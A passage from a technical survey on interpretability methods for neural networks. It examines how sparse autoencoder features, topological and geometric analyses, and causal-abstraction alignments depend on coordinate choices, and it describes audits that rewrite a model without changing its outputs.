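| Representations | (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (2, 4), (0, 4) |
| Lowest error if inputs 1 and 2 share an atom | 0.47 | 3.06 |
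| Lowest error if inputs 2 and 3 share an atom | 0.76 | 1.88 |
| Lowest error if inputs 1 and 3 share an atom | 1 | 4 |
| Best atoms | (0.97, 0.26) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.26, 0.97) |

Stretching the representation replaces a feature that fires on inputs 1 and 2 with one that fires on inputs 2 and 3. A researcher who labels features by the inputs that activate them would therefore describe the original and stretched copies differently, even though a rewritten readout gives both the same outputs.

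The difference disappears if the metric is rescaled to match the data. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) undoes a rescaling before the encoder, reapplies it after the decoder and undoes it again when measuring the error. From the same starting state, this procedure gives the same feature activations, gradients and weight updates as training without the rescaling.

Stretching activations more in some directions than in others can change which sparse autoencoder dictionary is best, but whether the architecture allows such a stretch depends on where the activations come from. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with the gains absorbed, it doesn't, so the best dictionary is well defined once the sparsity penalty λ is adjusted to the overall scale. For the value vectors in an attention head, every invertible stretch gives an equivalent model and possibly a different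 dictionary.

Even where the Euclidean metric is well defined, it may not reflect how much an error affects the model's computation. RMSNorm divides by length, so an error of 1 disturbs a block's input a hundred times less when the stream has length 1,000 than when it has length 10, but the squared error counts both equally. A few very large activations can also hide poor reconstruction elsewhere. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a GPT-2 experiment in which a standard autoencoder left only 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, but left 13.7% unexplained on a separate measure for content.

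Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that a small Euclidean error need not preserve distances between the model's predictions, as measured by the Fisher metric. They do not test how much this changes the features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) avoids the problem by training on the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the autoencoder. That error term is the same in all equivalent copies of the model, although the convention for atom lengths still depends on the coordinates.

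The choice of coordinates can matter even if the error stays Euclidean. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before encoding them, but reversed the whitening before measuring the error. The average accuracy of probes that read a single feature rose from about 0.75 to 0.81, while explained variance fell by about 0.04. They did not measure how many features the dictionaries trained with and without whitening shared.

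### The same data with a different seed

Features can also change when the data and the coordinates stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine, once for the encoder weights and once for the atoms. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

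Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, each with a different seed, about 35% of the features in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire.

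The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the coefficients had more overlap than TopK ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2. They used a looser criterion, counting a feature as reappearing in another run if any feature in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in another run 75% of the time. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

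| Type of autoencoder | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructs activations least accurately. More training did not make every TopK feature stable, and the share of unstable ones levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

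Unstable features contributed less to the model's predictions. Removing them raised the prediction loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable features, even though the comparison compensated for how rarely unstable features fire. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments, while stable features more often tracked phrases and meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different choices of atoms within the same subspace. In a simulation with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, the autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable atoms spanned a similar subspace across seeds, which fits this explanation. But the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the full width, so knowing the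 subspace does little to narrow down the direction of any one feature.

To get a more reproducible dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimated which features are stable using only one autoencoder. Its prediction from six statistics of a single run had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 from firing frequency alone.

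### Dictionaries of different sizes

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, is distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. If larger dictionaries only added detail, a large enough one might give a final list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units do not break down into smaller ones.

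"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two on Gemma 2 2B. To test completeness, the study inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Features whose decoder vectors had no close match in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest decoder vectors in the smallest dictionary was only about 0.3.

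"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features can be broken into smaller ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder approximated each direction as a sum of about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E, and a few others. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to match a breakdown to one of five feature descriptions, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the basic directions explained only 55% of the variance of the original directions, so the original features are not simply sums of the more basic ones.

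Sparsity itself encourages composite features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, is sparser because it needs only one active feature per object, even though it has no feature for "blue".

### When sparse features are provably recoverable

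Several theorems give conditions under which an autoencoder recovers the true features, and most of these conditions involve angles. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that the true features are nearly at right angles to one another. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost no input has more than one active feature, if no two features have a positive inner product. A stretch can break either condition because it can change the angles between features.

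*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable coefficients. For example, let the atoms be (1,0), (0,1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2,1) equals 2 times the first atom plus 1 times the second, but also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions are exact and use two features, so a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 has the same loss for either. A penalised autoencoder has a lower loss for the second version, whose coefficients add up to 2.41 instead of 3. This may partly explain why penalised autoencoders agree more across seeds.

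Nelson and colleagues show that both the atoms and the coefficients are nearly determined, up to order and sign, if the reconstruction error is small, the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and ‖W_dec z‖ is close to ‖z‖ for the combinations in the data. The last condition means that atoms active on the same input or on two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so it too depends on the metric.

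Tests on Pythia-160M gave mixed results. For an ordinary TopK autoencoder, the sets of active features in two runs had an average overlap (shared features divided by all features active in either run) of 0.40. Allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap to 0.63. Adding a training term for the near-perpendicular condition lowered it to 0.53, and a more powerful encoder lowered it further to 0.38, although that version had the smallest reconstruction error. The training term helped on the vision model DINOv2.

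*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* obtains a guarantee that does not involve angles. It trains on pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them, and reconstructs the difference between their two representations. Its theorem assumes that:

- representations are a linear function of the concepts;
- the concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there are at most as many of them as dimensions;
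- the changes in the data span all of these concepts;
- for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Without a sparsity requirement, a perfect autoencoder recovers the changes up to an invertible linear map, so its coordinates can mix concepts. Under the assumptions, the sparsest perfect autoencoder recovers the concepts up to order and scale. Suppose that half of the pairs change only the language and half only the gender. An autoencoder with one coordinate for each concept uses one non-zero coordinate per pair. If its coordinates were "language" and "language plus gender" instead, a change of language would affect both, and the average would rise to 1.5. If language and gender always changed together, both versions would use two coordinates per pair and would be equally sparse.

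All four assumptions survive an invertible linear map, and a reconstruction error of zero is zero in every metric. The theorem therefore holds in all linear coordinate systems. It applies only approximately to trained models, because they have some reconstruction error and because training uses the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which depends on scale, instead of the number of non-zero coordinates.

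The team tested the method on final-layer representations from Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are average correlations between known concepts and the matching learned coordinates, where 1 is perfect recovery. Unlike the autoencoders, the linear probe was trained with the concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best other sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
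| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies, gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large for correlated concepts in simple word pairs, where the assumptions are most plausible. It is small on the four realistic datasets, and the probe does better on all four. The theorem requires as many coordinates as there are varying concepts, but the experiments used as many coordinates as the representation has dimensions. Recovery dropped substantially when there were more coordinates than concepts.

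### What a list of features supports

A list of features can support claims about what a model represents. If a feature fires on one class of inputs and changing its coefficient alters the behaviour as expected, then the model represents something about that class along this direction, even if another dictionary divides the space differently. The behavioural test is necessary because a plausible description is not enough evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions of some features still predicted well where those features fired, although few features were stable across seeds.

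An autoencoder's list of features does not show how many features the model has, or that a concept corresponds to exactly one of them. A feature's absence from the list is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. The feature may be missing because the dictionary was too small, because training with that random seed produced other features, because a larger feature absorbed it, or because it contributes little to the squared error. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million features raised the model's prediction loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

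Repeating the training helps with only some of these causes. If a feature appears in 75% of runs, the chance that three independent runs all miss it is 1.6%. If it appears in 5% of runs, the chance is 86%, and nobody knows the rate for a feature that has never appeared. Runs with the same dictionary size and metric can also all miss a feature for the same reason. When labelled examples are available, a probe is a more sensitive test. On the refusal data above, the best autoencoder coordinate had a correlation of 0.62 with the concept, while the probe reached 0.90 on the same representations.

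## What survives nonlinear changes of coordinates

Linear relations such as b = 2a + c survive every linear change of coordinates, but a nonlinear change can destroy them. In the three-point example, the change (x, y) → (x, y + x²) is smooth and reversible, since subtracting x² undoes it. It moves a, b and c to (1,1), (2,5) and (0,1), so 2a + c is now (2,3), which no longer equals b.

An extra nonlinear layer or an analyst working with copied activations could undo such a rewrite. This raises the question of what would remain if an interpretation had to stay the same under every smooth, reversible rewrite of every layer.

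### Rank and level sets

Treat one layer as a function f of its input h. Its Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives, describes how small changes in h affect f(h). If A is the matrix of derivatives of the rewrite on the input side, and B that of the rewrite on the output side, J becomes

B J A⁻¹.

A and B can be any invertible matrices, so the right choice turns J into a matrix with r ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Here r is the rank of J, the number of independent directions in which the output can move. At a single point, the rank is therefore the only property of the Jacobian that survives every change of coordinates.

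The rank of a layer's Jacobian survives and can be informative. If a layer takes 1,000 numbers as input but its Jacobian has rank 20 throughout some region, then near any point of that region the layer's output depends only on 20 numbers computed from the input. For a sequence of layers, the ranks of products of consecutive Jacobians also survive. If two consecutive Jacobians each have rank 1, their product has rank 1 when the second layer is sensitive to the direction in which the first layer's output varies, and rank 0 otherwise.

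In practice, Jacobians are usually only approximately low rank, and approximate rank is not invariant. The Jacobian diag(1, 0.001) is approximately rank 1, but measuring the second output in units a thousand times smaller turns it into diag(1, 1). Counting the "large" singular values therefore requires a metric.

First derivatives also do not capture some invariant structure. The functions x² and x³ both have a derivative of zero at x = 0. No reversible change of coordinates turns one into the other, because x² sends x and −x to the same output, while x³ never sends two different inputs to the same output.

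A Jacobian with low rank at every point also does not guarantee that equally few numbers can continuously describe the map's output over the whole space. RMSNorm on a stream with two coordinates (ignoring ε and the gains) maps every non-zero vector to a point on a circle. Its Jacobian has rank 1 at each of these vectors, but no single number that varies continuously can distinguish all the points of a circle.

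A discrete example shows what survives globally. Let f send 1, 2 and 3 to 1, and 4 and 5 to 2. Let g send 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, and 5 to 2. Both functions reduce five values to two. A level set is the set of all inputs that share an output. Relabelling inputs and outputs preserves the sizes of the level sets, which are 3 and 2 for f but 4 and 1 for g, so no relabelling turns f into g. These sizes are the only invariant. If two functions on the same five numbers have level sets of the same sizes, one can match the sets by size and relabel the inputs and outputs to turn one function into the other.

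For smooth functions, the useful property of a level set is its shape, for example whether it is a line, a circle or two separate circles. Counting points no longer helps, because a smooth reversible map can stretch a short open interval into an infinite line. In the three-point example, the readout's level sets are the lines on which x + y is constant. A smooth change of coordinates may bend these lines, but a and c still lie on the same one.

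The inputs of a real network are texts or images, which stay fixed when its representations are relabelled. Relabelling therefore preserves which inputs share a representation, as well as how many do. But this may be uninformative for a transformer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives different texts different activations at every layer, ignoring rounding. If no two texts share a representation at a layer, the only thing that survives arbitrary relabelling there is the fact that their representations all differ.

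### Sparsity and the search for a restriction

Sparsity does not survive. A readout with weights (1,1) on x and y uses both coordinates, but in the new coordinates u = x + y and v = y its weights are (1,0). More generally, if a layer has constant rank r near a point, there are coordinates around that point in which the layer copies r numbers and sets the rest to zero. Since such coordinates exist for any such layer, finding them reveals only the layer's rank. Anyone who believes that sparse features or connections are important has to restrict which changes of coordinates are allowed.

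The data could restrict which changes of coordinates are allowed. The adjacency of pixels and the order of words are meaningful, and arbitrary relabelling would destroy both. But then the analyst supplies the structure, and the network may not use it.

It could also come from the random starting weights. If a tiny change in the weights completely changes which coordinates make a layer sparse, those coordinates are probably accidental. One could therefore allow only coordinates that are stable under such changes. This is reasonable, but calling a change "tiny" requires a metric on the weights, which was also the difficulty with flat minima.

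The training algorithm could also be used to restrict the allowed coordinate changes, but the privileged basis that Adam produces is not part of what the network computes. The architecture restricts them most clearly. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, for example, only rotations and uniform scaling leave the network's form intact. But this restriction doesn't determine whether a concept lies along a straight line or a curve in that stream.

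### The topology of a shape and of a sample

Topology studies what continuous reversible maps preserve, such as the number of separate pieces, loops and cavities in a shape. These properties belong to the underlying shape on which representations lie, but an analyst has only a finite sample of its points. In two or more dimensions, a smooth reversible map can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. So on a fixed test set, smooth reversible maps preserve only what arbitrary relabelling of the points preserves.

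Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found the days of the week arranged on a circle in language models, and numbers on a helix. A smooth change of coordinates can move seven points from a circle onto a straight line, so the circle is a topological finding only if intermediate cases fill the gaps between the days. The turns of a helix are not topological even if numbers fill it completely, because rotating each horizontal slice by an angle proportional to its height straightens the helix into a vertical line.

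Persistent homology uses distances to estimate topology from a sample. In a common version, one chooses a distance r, links every pair of points at most r apart, and fills in every triangle whose three sides are links. As r grows, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The values of r at which groups merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. Analysts usually treat features that last over a wide range of r as real.

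The result depends on the metric. Take four points on a circle, (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and stretch the second axis fourfold:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four sides | 1.41 each | 4.12 each |
| Two diagonals | 2 and 2 | 2 and 8 |
| Loop present | From r = 1.41 to r = 2 | Never |

After the stretch, the short diagonal is already a link when the sides appear, so both triangles fill in immediately. The underlying shape is now an ellipse, which still has a loop. With a denser sample of 100 points, spaced at equal angles before the stretch, the loop is visible from about r = 0.25 to about r = 2. But for any sample, a strong enough stretch can hide the loop again.

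A loop that persistent homology finds in activations is evidence about topology only if the sample is dense relative to the shape's narrowest parts, as measured in the chosen metric. Language models pose a further difficulty because texts are discrete, so the continuous shape between them is the analyst's idealisation.

### Distances along a surface

Stretching a surface changes distances measured along it, though people often call these distances intrinsic and suggest that they avoid the problems of straight-line distance. In geometry, "intrinsic" means that the distances depend only on the lengths of short steps along the surface, not on how the surface sits in the surrounding space. Rolling up a sheet of paper brings opposite edges close together but changes no distance along the paper, because the short steps keep their lengths, which they would not if the sheet were stretched.

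On the circle in the previous example, the point at 45° is halfway along the arc from (1,0) to (0,1), at an arc length of 0.79 from each end. If we recompute the arc lengths with the Euclidean metric after the fourfold stretch, the point is no longer halfway, because it is 2.85 from the first end and 1.44 from the second.

Distances along the surface stay the same only if the metric changes with the coordinates. For a nonlinear rewrite, the earlier rule applies at each point, so the metric M(h) becomes J⁻ᵀM(h)J⁻¹, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the rewrite at h. Analysts who link each sample to its nearest neighbours and add up the Euclidean lengths of the links do not follow this rule, because they use the Euclidean metric both to choose the links and to measure them, whatever the coordinates.

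### Pullback metrics in generative models

Some models provide a metric that does follow the rule. Many generative image models have a decoder f that turns a short vector z, called a latent vector, into an image. One can measure a step in the latent space by how much it changes the image. A small step δ changes the image by approximately Jδ, where J is now the Jacobian of the decoder, so its squared length is

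‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ.

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric. If a smooth reversible map g rewrites the latent vectors, the decoder has to undo g first, so its Jacobian becomes JJ_g⁻¹, where J_g is the Jacobian of g. The factors of J_g cancel when we compute lengths and angles with the metric, so no such change of coordinates affects them. The Fisher metric on language-model states has the same form, with predicted probabilities in place of images. Someone still has to choose how to measure differences between images, and the sum of squared pixel differences is a poor guide to how similar two pictures look.

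Regions without training data cause a further problem. There the decoder's output may be meaningless while still changing little, so the shortest path between two images can run through latent vectors that correspond to no realistic image. A remedy is to include the decoder's uncertainty. Suppose that the decoder produces a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel, and an image is the mean plus σ(z) times independent random noise with variance 1. Averaging JᵀJ over the noise gives

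J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

If the uncertainty rises steeply away from the data, the second term makes such paths longer.

The next example has two latent coordinates, two pixels and a decoder with mean μ(z) = z. All the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and both standard deviations rise at a constant rate from the circle to its centre. The shortest path between two opposite points of the circle depends on how far they rise:

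| Rise in each standard deviation | Length of the shortest path | Closest approach to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.87 |

The distance between the same two images varies from 2 to 3, depending on an uncertainty estimate for a region with no data to check it against. Training a neural network to predict σ does not ensure that σ is large there, so designers often build this in, for example by making σ grow with the distance, usually Euclidean, from cluster centres in the latent space. The metric is then invariant if one carries the fitted σ over to new coordinates, but generally not if one refits σ in those coordinates.

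### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Allowing nonlinear maps also affects claims about which algorithm a network runs. Causal abstraction tests such claims by intervention. An analyst proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for a part of the representation that plays the same role.

For example, in one task the network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", then compares them. To test whether the network has the variable "left pair equal", the analyst runs it on a base input and a source input, copies the part that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. The output should match what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is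 the share of trials in which it does.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the analyst first applies a reversible alignment map to the representation, swaps some of the new coordinates and then maps back. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, learns an orthogonal map for this purpose. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues ask what happens without that restriction. They prove that any algorithm for the task can be aligned perfectly with any network, provided that:

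- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs have different representations in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible output is the strict first choice for at least one vector;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

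The proof builds the alignment map like a lookup table. Because different inputs have different representations, the map can give each input a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. If two inputs have the codes (1,1) and (2,2), swapping the first coordinate gives (2,1), which belongs to neither input. The map can therefore send (2,1) back to any unused vector that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many such vectors by continuity, and the swaps produce only countably many codes, so an unused vector is always available.

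This construction uses arbitrary one-to-one maps, which need not be continuous. Requiring them to be smooth would not help on a finite test set, because a smooth map can send the finitely many vectors involved wherever the lookup table does.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* makes a related point about reversible recodings.

This 2026 paper points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

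Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons on the equality task and compared orthogonal maps with reversible neural networks as alignment maps. With orthogonal maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are no longer linearly accessible there. With the reversible networks, which are nonlinear, accuracy was nearly perfect in all layers. Even when the weights of the network under study were random, the most complex of these maps reached over 80% accuracy.

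The nonlinear maps failed for one proposed algorithm, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing between the task's two answers. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks.

They also tested whether Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters could complete texts such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with the right name. The proposed variable records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps at the middle layer, accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. These models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and the alignment map must be supplying part of the solution.

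In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Accuracy with orthogonal maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Of the two kinds of map, only the orthogonal one could therefore distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

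### Which maps to admit

Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the nonlinear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but if maps are unrestricted, every variable can be found in every network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of admissible maps. They accept even unrestricted maps for a minimal notion of implementation, since these maps give an analyst control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such implementation explains the behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs or after further training.

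They add that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees. In the main experiments, this is true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. The networks learned the maps for the other algorithms very well, so we can't rely on such maps being hard to learn.

Linearity is the most common restriction, and the Pythia results show that it makes the test informative. Geiger and colleagues also know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. But most researchers searched with linear maps, which partly explains why no such variable is known in large models. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their own inclination towards linear maps. They also found that orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own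 accuracy, so even these maps can help solve the task.

Linear maps can also find variables that the model does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the output. A suitable map can still link the directions for number and gender and make gender appear to control the verb.

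To see how, let the first coordinate be −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and let the second, the gender neuron, be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The base sentence, whose subject is a man, is at (−1,−3), and the source sentence, whose subject is a woman, is at (−1,3). Rotating the axes by 45° and swapping the component along (0.71, 0.71) adds (3,3) to the base. The result is (2,0), and the model writes "are". If the gender neuron took the values −1 and 1 instead, the same swap would give (0,0), halfway between singular and plural. The gender neuron has no outgoing weights, so rescaling it leaves every output of the model unchanged, but it can change whether this rotation passes the test.

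A general invertible linear map makes the illusion easier to produce, because it can read one direction and write to another, like the oblique projections described earlier. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report finding such parasite features in pretrained models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

A looser restriction would allow nonlinear maps that are not too complex. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy as training advanced, so the complexity a map needs does carry information about what the model has learned. But it is hard to decide how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers debated the same trade-off for probes without resolving it. Complexity also depends on the coordinates, because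 changing them nonlinearly can turn a simple map into a complicated one.

Even a very simple map can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the equality task that computes "left pair equal" in one variable and the final answer directly from all four inputs in another. It has no variable for "right pair equal", but if the two variables are 1 for true and −1 for false, their product is "right pair equal". Replacing the second variable with this product therefore recodes the circuit as the natural one. Allowing only linear maps would exclude this recoding, but allowing only simple maps probably would not. Geiger and colleagues accept the recoding as an implementation but doubt that it explains how the circuit succeeds.

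Geiger and colleagues favour generalisation as the restriction when the aim is to explain behaviour. This restriction rules out lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the new names. Geiger and colleagues also report that, in work by Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

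Another advantage of testing generalisation is that the analyst doesn't have to decide about linearity in advance. But the result depends on which inputs the analyst holds out. The nonlinear maps that reached 100% in random models had passed a test on unseen examples, and failed only the stricter test with new names. Parasite features may pass even strict tests. The gender neuron in the constructed example responds to every man and woman, so the swap would work equally well with nouns the analyst had never used.

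*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further partial remedies: each variable should have its own part of the network, tests should penalise maps that assume away causal influences, and interventions should change several variables at once. The gender neuron can be checked more directly. Setting it to zero during an ordinary run changes no output, which shows that the model does not use it. In a trained model, though, a direction that records gender may also serve other purposes, so removing it could change the output for unrelated reasons.

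## Testing a measurement by rewriting the model

Algebra can show that some measurements survive a change of coordinates. Linear discriminant scores, for example, stay the same under every invertible linear map. Many measurements used in practice are too complicated for this approach because they combine rescaling, random sampling and a cut-off. An evaluator can still test them by rewriting the model so that its outputs stay the same and then measuring again. Karasan tested a score computed from activations this way, and Kim tested scores computed from gradients.

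### The procedure

1. State the claim that the measurement should support and the decision that depends on it.
2. Choose the changes of coordinates that the claim has to withstand.
3. Rewrite the model with several of these changes, from mild to strong.
4. Check that every rewritten copy gives the same outputs as the original, and discard any copy that does not.
5. Recompute the measurement and the decision on each copy. Keep everything else the same, including thresholds and random seeds.
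6. Repeat the measurement on the original model with a new random seed, and compare this change with the change caused by rewriting.

Which maps are relevant depends on the claim being tested. If a large gradient is supposed to show that a component matters to what the model computes, the finding should be the same in every copy with the same outputs. But a gradient can also be used to predict the effect of the next training step, which depends on the coordinates, so a measurement used for that purpose should not be required to be invariant. In Kim's audits of attention layers, one step at the same learning rate would have changed the product of two paired weight matrices about 10 to 23 times as much after the rewrite as before.

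The maps also have to preserve the model's function exactly. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) studies an idealised attention block and treats LayerNorm and biases as perturbations that break some of its symmetries. Approximate symmetries can be useful in theory, but in an audit they leave it unclear whether a measurement changed because of the coordinates or the function. Kim recommends proving exactness on paper first, and stopping if the component has no exact symmetry.

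A mathematically exact rewrite can still change a network's outputs when a computer rounds the numbers. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that each store one picture by computing the colour at any position. A second model, the reader, has to classify the picture from the network's weights. Some of the networks use sine functions, so in exact arithmetic, shifting a bias by a whole period leaves the picture unchanged. But in a common 16-bit number format, rounding can substantially change the shifted network's outputs, so the team computed the rewrites in 64-bit arithmetic.

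The comparison should be item by item, because totals can hide changes. When Cha and colleagues shifted the biases of 10,000 stored photographs by one period, 7.3% of a published reader's predictions changed, but its accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 57.6% because the gains and losses almost cancelled.

If a measurement is random, the evaluator needs to repeat it on both the original and the rewritten model. Suppose a reader guesses uniformly among six classes on the original weights and always answers "circle" on the rewritten ones. Two answers to the original differ five times in six, as do an answer to the original and an answer to the rewritten version. An evaluator who repeated the measurement only on the original would therefore see no sign that the rewrite had an effect. Cha and colleagues asked language models to classify shapes from printed weights, three times for each version of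 60 networks. One model's answers differed in 13.3% of pairs from the original weights and in 15.7% of pairs with one answer from each version. Its accuracy fell from 88.3% on the original weights to 81.1% on the rewritten ones, but a test for any difference in the distribution of answers was inconclusive.

### Parallel analysis depends on the axes

Karasan audited a score for question answering with retrieved documents, where a system gives a language model a passage that may or may not contain the evidence needed for the answer. The score is meant to detect from the model's representations whether the passage contains that evidence. The method finds the main directions in which the passage's token representations vary, then measures how much of the correct answer's token representations lies in those directions. If the score exceeds a threshold, the passage counts as containing the evidence.

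Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, is a method for choosing how many directions to keep. Even uncorrelated data vary more in some directions than in others by chance, so the method compares the real data with a version that has no correlations. The representations form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and shuffling each column separately keeps its values but breaks the connections between columns. Karasan shuffled the table 50 times, computed the variances along the principal components each time and used the 95th percentile for each component as its reference. The method keeps components in order of decreasing variance until one does not exceed its reference.

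Shuffling ties the result to the coordinate axes. On average, the covariance matrix of the shuffled table has the same diagonal as the real one and zeros elsewhere. A rotation leaves the variances along the real principal components unchanged, but it changes the diagonal. One of Karasan's proofs uses data that vary along a single direction, here with variance 1:

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
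|---|---|---|
| Direction of variation | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| Largest variance in the real data | 1 | 1 |
| Variances of the columns | 1, 0, 0 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 |
| Largest variance after shuffling | 1 | Close to 4/9 |
| Components kept | 0 | 1 |

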